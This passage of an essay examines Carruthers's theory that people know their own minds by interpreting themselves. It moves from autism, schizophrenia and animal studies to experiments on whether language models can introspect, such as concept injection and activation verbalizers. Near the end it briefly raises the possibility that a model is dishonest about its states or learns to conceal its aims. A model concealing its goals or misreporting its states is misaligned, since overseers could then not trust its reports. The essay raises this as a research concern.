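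Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, compared this kind of explicit, verbal task with a non-verbal one like those researchers use with animals. Autistic participants did worse than others on the explicit task but not on the non-verbal one. People who were better at mindreading also did better on the explicit task, but mindreading was unrelated to scores on the non-verbal task. Scores on the two tasks did not correlate with each other.

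A correlation between mindreading and confidence judgments could come from a third ability, such as language, so Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2021) added an experimental test in *Linking metacognition and mindreading*. Williams and Sophie Lind, who had argued for the inner channel in 2009, worked with Carruthers on the study. The researchers first found the same pattern as before in autistic children and adolescents. Then they had adults without autism do the tasks with or without a simultaneous task that required mindreading. If judging one's own confidence uses the mindreading faculty, keeping that faculty busy should make the judgments worse.

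A second task that involved mindreading interfered only with the explicit task. Because doing any two things at once is hard, the researchers also tried second tasks that didn't involve mindreading. *The future of metacognition research*, a review of the field, reports that a similarly demanding task of this kind did not make people's confidence ratings less accurate.

This is the best evidence since 2009 that people use some of the same mental resources to understand themselves and others. It counts against Nichols and Stich, because the self-monitoring mechanism they propose should have been unaffected. But Carruthers and his co-authors can still disagree about introspection, because an inner channel into the mindreading faculty would also be of little use while that faculty was busy. The evidence may also be compatible with Goldman's view. He holds that understanding others by simulation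 requires introspection, so a mindreading task might take up the capacity people need for judging their own confidence.

Other research makes the link with autism look less secure. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people bet on their answers. Students with more autistic traits bet less accurately, as did people with more autistic traits in a sample from the general population. However, adults with an autism diagnosis were as accurate as people of similar age and IQ, although they took longer. The extra time could mean that they used a more laborious method, but that is a guess.

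Studies of memory have been just as inconsistent. *Intact context memory performance in adults with autism spectrum disorder* describes earlier work in which some researchers found no difference between autistic and non-autistic people in how well they judged their own memories. Others found a difference in children but not adults, or for remembered events but not for general knowledge. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* mentions studies in which autistic people's metacognition was better than average.

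A single measure can mix up accuracy with modesty. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* compared employees' estimates of how they did on a reasoning test with their actual results. Among low scorers, autistic employees overestimated themselves less than their colleagues did, and among high scorers, they underestimated themselves more. They may simply have expected lower scores however they did, which would make the low scorers look more insightful and the high scorers less. That general tendency would not show whether they had access to their own thinking.

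Carruthers therefore no longer has autism as a reliable example of mindreading and metacognition failing together. The dual-task experiment doesn't depend on autism, so I expect it to still count as evidence if the clinical findings turn out to be weaker than they first seemed.

### Schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is moving their limbs or putting thoughts into their heads. Psychiatrists call these passivity symptoms. Nichols and Stich argued that these patients have lost track of their own intentions while still understanding other people normally, which would be mindreading without metacognition.

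Carruthers attributes the symptoms to a fault in the control of movement. When someone reaches for a glass, her brain uses a forward model to predict how the movement will look and feel. Because the prediction normally matches what she feels, the movement seems to be her own. If the prediction is wrong or missing, her arm seems to move by itself. A patient who concludes that somebody else is moving it is interpreting a very strange experience, and her ability to interpret herself may be normal.

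The explanation is convincing for limbs but needs more work for inserted thoughts, because it is less obvious what the brain would predict about a thought. Carruthers can apply it to inner speech, which he regards as a rehearsed action. In *Guilt by dissociation*, Robbins (2009) considered it premature to conclude that the clinical evidence contains no dissociations. Benjamin Wiffen and Anthony David focused on schizophrenia patients' lack of insight into their own illness. They noted that many patients have trouble with both mindreading and metacognition, and suggested that the two abilities are linked but separable. Schizophrenia affects so many abilities that it is a poor test of either view.

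### Children

If children could introspect their beliefs, one might expect them to understand their own mistakes before they understood other people's. Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson (2001) combined 178 studies of false-belief tasks and found that children begin to answer correctly about themselves and about others at about the same age. In one such task, children discover that a sweet packet contains pencils. Three-year-olds who wrongly say that another child will expect pencils in the packet also tend to say that they had expected pencils themselves.

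Confidence judgments fit this timetable. *The future of metacognition research* points out that children learn to rate their own performance explicitly at four or five. They begin to pass mindreading tests at about the same age. But children learn many things at that age, so the match is only indirect evidence that these two skills reflect a single ability.

Heinz Wimmer and colleagues (1988) found an exception when they asked about knowledge instead of false belief. Young children said whether they knew what was in a box and whether another child knew. Fourteen children were right only about themselves, while two were right only about the other child.

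This result need not show early self-knowledge, because a child can answer "Do you know what's in the box?" without thinking about her own knowledge. She can try to say what is in it, and if "a pencil" comes to mind, she says yes. She can't answer the question about the other child this way, because she has to consider whether he looked inside. The false-belief tasks are a fairer comparison, since a child can't discover what she used to think by checking what she thinks now.

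Carruthers also relied on research suggesting that mindreading begins much earlier. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-old infants an actor who had not seen a toy move from one box to another. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy now was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. In a study by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007), two-year-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search before she did so. If infants can do this, four-year-olds may pass both kinds of spoken test together because their language and self-control have developed, rather than because either ability begins at that age.

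These infant studies have not replicated well. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four well-known tasks that measure where people look in anticipation, and reproduced the original result in only one. Southgate and Csibra themselves took part in a later attempt, led by Dora Kampis (2021), which failed to replicate the 2007 study in two laboratories. Some researchers blame the methods, since we can't infer what an infant understands if she doesn't anticipate anything. Even so, Carruthers can no longer treat mindreading in infancy as established.

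Carruthers doesn't need the infant evidence for his main claim. Even without it, the spoken tests show no sign that children understand their own minds before other people's. But he does lose a reason to think that mindreading develops before self-knowledge, which would have been hard for Goldman to explain.

### Monkeys that decline to answer

Animals could provide the opposite dissociation. If monkeys monitor their own thinking but can't understand other minds, metacognition must be possible without mindreading.

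The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether a pattern of dots on a screen was dense or sparse. Correct answers earned food, and mistakes brought a delay. The monkeys could also skip a trial. They did this mainly for patterns near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they made most of their mistakes, and people given the same task behaved similarly. One possible explanation is that the monkeys knew they were unsure.

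Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) let monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey could choose a risky bet, which won three tokens if its answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, or a safe option that always earned one. Monkeys took the risk more often after correct answers. They had learned to bet while judging pictures, and they still bet sensibly when the researchers gave them a memory task.

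Carruthers explains both results without metacognition. A monkey facing a borderline pattern is about equally inclined to answer "dense" and "sparse". It hesitates, finds this unpleasant, and chooses the response that ends the discomfort. In the betting task, the monkey finds the risky option attractive only if it strongly believes that *this* picture is the right one. On his account, the monkey needs beliefs of different strengths about the pictures, but no beliefs about its beliefs.

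Justin Couchman, Smith and colleagues replied that evidence of metacognition in a species without mindreading would strongly favour Goldman's order, and that evolution also made this order more plausible. But researchers dispute whether monkeys lack mindreading. Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos (2005) found that rhesus monkeys preferred to steal grapes from a person who couldn't see them, which suggests that they understand at least something about what others see.

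Kornell, Bennett Schwartz and Son appealed to what they called an emerging standard definition in psychology, which counts monitoring and controlling one's own thinking as metacognition. By that definition, the monkeys have metacognition, and metacognition has little to do with mindreading. In his response, Carruthers kept his narrower definition.

The definition of metacognition can't settle the dispute over monkeys. If the word covers any useful response to uncertainty, monkeys have metacognition, but Carruthers never claimed that such responses depend on mindreading. If it covers only thoughts about thoughts, monkeys are evidence against his view only if someone shows that they have such thoughts. The philosopher Joëlle Proust accepted that people sometimes interpret themselves with the concepts they use for others, but argued that metacognition can also rely on experience alone. A feeling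 of uncertainty can guide a decision without any concept of belief, and she thought Carruthers had overlooked how different this is from interpreting oneself.

The experiments on autism and dual tasks compared explicit and non-verbal tasks directly. Mindreading skill correlated with accuracy on the explicit tasks but not on the non-verbal ones. Nicholson and colleagues concluded that the tasks psychologists use with animals don't draw on the same resources as the explicit ones. The results fit more than one interpretation, since Carruthers can say that the animal tasks measure ordinary decision-making, while Proust can say that they measure a kind of metacognition that doesn't need mindreading. The missing correlation could also mean that one of the tests is too crude to pick up differences between people.

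Carruthers has since moved closer to her view. In *Model-free metacognition* (2022), he and Williams discuss forms of metacognition that do not require a model of the mind. The term comes from research on learning, where a model-free learner responds to what has gone well or badly without representing why. An animal could respond to its own uncertainty in this way without knowing that it has beliefs. That would greatly narrow the old disagreement about monkeys without changing his claim about how people know their own beliefs.

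### What metacognition evolved for

One natural view is that people can think about their own thinking because doing so helps them control it. A hunter who could notice gaps in his reasoning, for example, would plan better. If metacognition evolved for this purpose, it would probably have its own connections to the systems it controls, and Carruthers's evolutionary argument against an inner channel would fail.

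Carruthers replies that people often misjudge what they have learned and have only limited success in improving their own reasoning by reflecting on it. He concludes from this that natural selection favoured mindreading for dealing with other people, and that using it on oneself was largely a by-product.

Poor performance is weak evidence about an ability's purpose, because an ability can evolve for a task and still be mediocre at it. People are also better at monitoring themselves in some conditions than in others. Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky (1991) had students learn pairs of words and predict which ones they would remember. Predictions made immediately after studying a pair had an average correlation of 0.38 with later recall. When the students waited a little before predicting, the correlation was 0.90.

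The improvement is large, but it doesn't clearly favour introspection. A student who waits can test herself by trying to remember the second word, then base her prediction on whether it comes to mind. She is then judging her memory by what it produces, as Carruthers would expect.

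## Whether AI systems' reports about themselves can be trusted

Carruthers's 2009 article does not discuss AI systems, and he does not appear to have written about their self-reports since. Other people have applied his ideas to them. The interest is partly practical, because if a chatbot could reliably report its aims, its developers could find them out by asking.

The split-brain patient on his way to get a Coke spoke fluently and confidently about himself but was wrong, so fluency and confidence do not show that a speaker has access to the state he reports. They are even weaker evidence in a language model, a program that learns to predict text, because the text it learns from includes many people's descriptions of their own minds. A model can learn to imitate these descriptions without examining itself. To judge its report, we need to know whether the report depends on the model's internal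 state or on evidence that an outsider could use equally well.

Carruthers's reason for denying that people have direct access to their own decisions may not apply to language models. He thinks mindreading evolved for dealing with other people and so never acquired a connection to a person's own decisions, but language models have no such history. Each layer of a model passes its results to later layers, so nothing obvious stops the model from using information about its own processing when it answers a question. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may be better at introspection than people. A model that could only interpret itself might still be accurate. If it worked out its own tendencies from good evidence, its reports would be worth taking seriously, though no more than those of an outsider with the same evidence.

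### An elephant poem and a temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, examined two kinds of report by Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included brainstorming, revision and reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the description most likely imitated how human writers talk.

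The second concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The user sets it, and the model has no direct access to the value. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high".

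Comșa and Shanahan count the second case as a minimal form of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

On Carruthers's definition this is not introspection, because the model read its own words and drew a conclusion from them, as he thinks people do with their inner speech. Comșa and Shanahan note that their definition matches theories on which people know themselves by applying their theory of mind to themselves, though they take no stand on how human introspection works. They are willing to call such a process introspection, while Carruthers calls it the alternative to introspection, so all three could agree about everything Gemini did.

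Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that the temperature report is only an inference. Someone who learns from a thermometer that she has a fever has not introspected her temperature. The researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or video-game creatures called murlocs. The models nearly always reported a "high" temperature after a crazy sentence and a "low" one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models then judged the temperature used to generate their own and one another's sentences. The model that had written a sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than chance.

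Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. This is still looser than Carruthers's definition in one respect. The man who decides to fetch a book will usually know his decision better than any observer, so he would be introspecting by their definition, while Carruthers says he is interpreting himself with better evidence. A model could likewise outperform every outsider without knowing about itself in a different way than they do.

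### Comparing a model with its near twin

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from the same facts. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. They concluded that the first model had privileged access to information about itself.

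But a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A woman may predict her identical twin's choices better than a stranger can, simply because she would choose the same things. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) accounts for this similarity in its test of 21 openly available models, which were given no special training.

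They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. First they calculated how much more probable the model made one sentence than a slightly different one. Then they asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English. If a model can use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

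On the 294 pairs of sentences where the models' answers differed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result, even for strings of random words, where there was no right answer for the models to agree on. The models understood the questions well enough to do better than chance on grammar, but they seem to use different knowledge when they write a sentence and when they answer a question about one.

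This test is careful, but it covers only one kind of internal state, which doesn't much resemble a belief. A person probably can't say how likely she was to produce a given sentence either. Larger models, or models trained to report on themselves, might do better.

### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, changed the internal state of Claude models directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what the model is working on. Lindsey asked the models about a word such as "dust", recorded the activations and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding the difference to a model's activations during a new conversation introduced the concept of dust, although the word appeared nowhere in the text. Lindsey then asked the model whether it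 detected an injected thought.

A report had to meet four criteria to count as introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: it describes the state correctly.
- Grounding: it would have been different if the state had been different.
- Internality: the model does not work out the answer by reading what it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own state before reporting it.

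The last criterion rules out a model that begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" only because the injection pushes it towards that word. This criterion is also the closest to metacognition in Carruthers's sense, and Lindsey had only indirect evidence that any model met it.

With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the successes. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may differ for current models.

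Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles one of Carruthers's human cases. Lindsey wrote a model's reply for it, using an out-of-place word such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey planted the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the word had no such effect.

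Lindsey concludes that Opus 4.1 checks its earlier intentions. However, Wegner and Wheatley's participants also claimed an intention more readily after hearing a matching word, and they seem to have inferred it. Opus 4.1 used internal evidence that no reader of the conversation had, but it may still have inferred an intention from that evidence.

Other researchers have tested how well models detect injections. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more likely to answer "yes" to any question. But the model could pick out which of ten sentences had received the injection up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify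 what had been injected. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models seem to have direct access to a vague signal and then guess its meaning. Carruthers could accept this mixture in people, since he allows direct access to feelings.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how such reports arise. They altered the activations at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or altered nothing, and asked the model which position had changed. They scored only the first thing the model produced, so it had no earlier output of its own to read. Three fairly small models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent correct.

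The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One small group of heads influenced whether the models reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position they named. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different position, the models most often named that position.

The reports therefore depend on the internal change and are not just imitations of human talk. But the researchers selected the concepts that each model located best. When they shuffled the digits labelling the positions, Llama produced false reports of a change in 87 per cent of the trials without one.

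Detecting a change may also fall short of metacognition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post that cites earlier work by Carruthers, describes a creature that has learned to call out when it sees red. It might be responding to a red apple or to its own experience of red, and its behaviour may not show which. Researchers faced the same difficulty with monkeys that skip hard trials. A model could likewise respond to an unusual activation without representing it as a state of its own. Zou and colleagues still count detection as introspective access if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Carruthers's definition of metacognition is narrower and requires a thought about a mental state.

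The temperature case shows how much depends on the definition.

| Definition | What it requires | Does inferring one's temperature from one's own text count? |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | A reliable method that is not self-interpretation and differs in kind from knowing other minds | No |
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report that the state helped to cause | Yes, if the answer is right |
| Binder and colleagues | Knowledge of oneself that the training data could not supply | Yes, which Lindsey considers a flaw |
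| Song, Lederman and colleagues | More reliability than an outsider could get with no more computation | No |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | No |

### Reporting preferences

Carruthers's thesis is about attitudes such as beliefs and decisions, and a planted concept of dust is not an attitude. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) came closer to testing the thesis by studying preferences. They invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. They trained a model to choose as each character would, without telling it the preferences. In separate conversations, they asked it how much weight the character gave to each feature.

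Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the ones the researchers had set, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. The researchers also compared 32 pairs of models that all chose well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. In the accurate reporters, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing were more similar to those that mattered for reporting (0.34 against 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match).

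The accurate reports thus seem to draw on the same stored information as the choices, which is good evidence that the model was not making them up. But the preferences belong to Gregor Samsa, so the model may be stating what it has learned about him, just as the woman who says "1066, I believe" is stating a date and not reporting on herself.

Training a model to report on itself can also produce correct answers for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training led models to rely on signals that were correlated with the state they were reporting but causally unrelated to it. When the researchers altered the models' internal values and trained them to report the altered values, the reports became more accurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. A model's score on familiar questions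 about itself is therefore a poor guide to whether it has access to the state it reports.

### Translating activations into English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers of AI Šekrst and Geld apply Carruthers's theory directly, citing his 2011 book. They discuss a method Anthropic introduced for putting a model's activations into words. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a stored activation and describes it in English. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

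Šekrst and Geld object that a false description can pass this test. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be wrong about what the state does without lowering the score much.

They say the verbalizer is a machine version of Carruthers's account of self-knowledge. It interprets a model's state after the event, but its output reads like a report of the model's thoughts, so readers take the interpretation for first-person testimony. Anthropic encouraged that reading by announcing a way of turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

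The warning is sound, but the comparison is inexact, because the verbalizer receives the activation itself, while the mindreading faculty in Carruthers's account receives only the effects of a decision. Even direct access to a state does not guarantee a true report of it. The verbalizer can still misdescribe the activation, partly because it was first trained on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation, rather than on verified accounts of what the activations did.

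Anthropic's researchers checked their main findings by other means. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to calculate the matching change in the activation, and made that change in the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such tests, but point out that developers most want explanations of hidden goals and deception, for which they have no known answer to check against.

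### Beliefs, goals and experiences

A model's report of a belief or goal is best treated as a hypothesis, which developers can test against the model's behaviour in varied situations and against what another model concludes from the same conversation. If the other model does equally well, the self-report adds nothing. Developers can also alter the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. The people who confabulate in Carruthers's examples are sincere, but a model might be dishonest about its states even if it had good access to them. Lindsey warns that such a model could learn to conceal its aims.

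Reports of experience are harder to assess. Carruthers's 2009 article is neutral on phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain, and he limits his thesis to propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and decisions. His argument therefore gives no reason either to believe or to dismiss a chatbot that says it is in pain.

The injection experiments don't settle the matter either. When Lindsey injected the concept of text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model identified it as something to do with loudness or shouting and called it overly intense. Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected the right concept, but not that anything felt intense.

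In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems*, Perez and Long (2023) thought current models' reports of this kind were spurious, often because they reflect what people would say. They proposed training models on questions about themselves with known answers, hoping the ability would extend to questions about morally significant states. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that hope, because a model can learn to answer the training questions without its answers depending on the states they concern. Tang and colleagues' remedy would be difficult to apply to experience, because researchers can plant the concept of dust in a model and check whether the model reports it, but nobody knows how to plant a pain or confirm that one is there.
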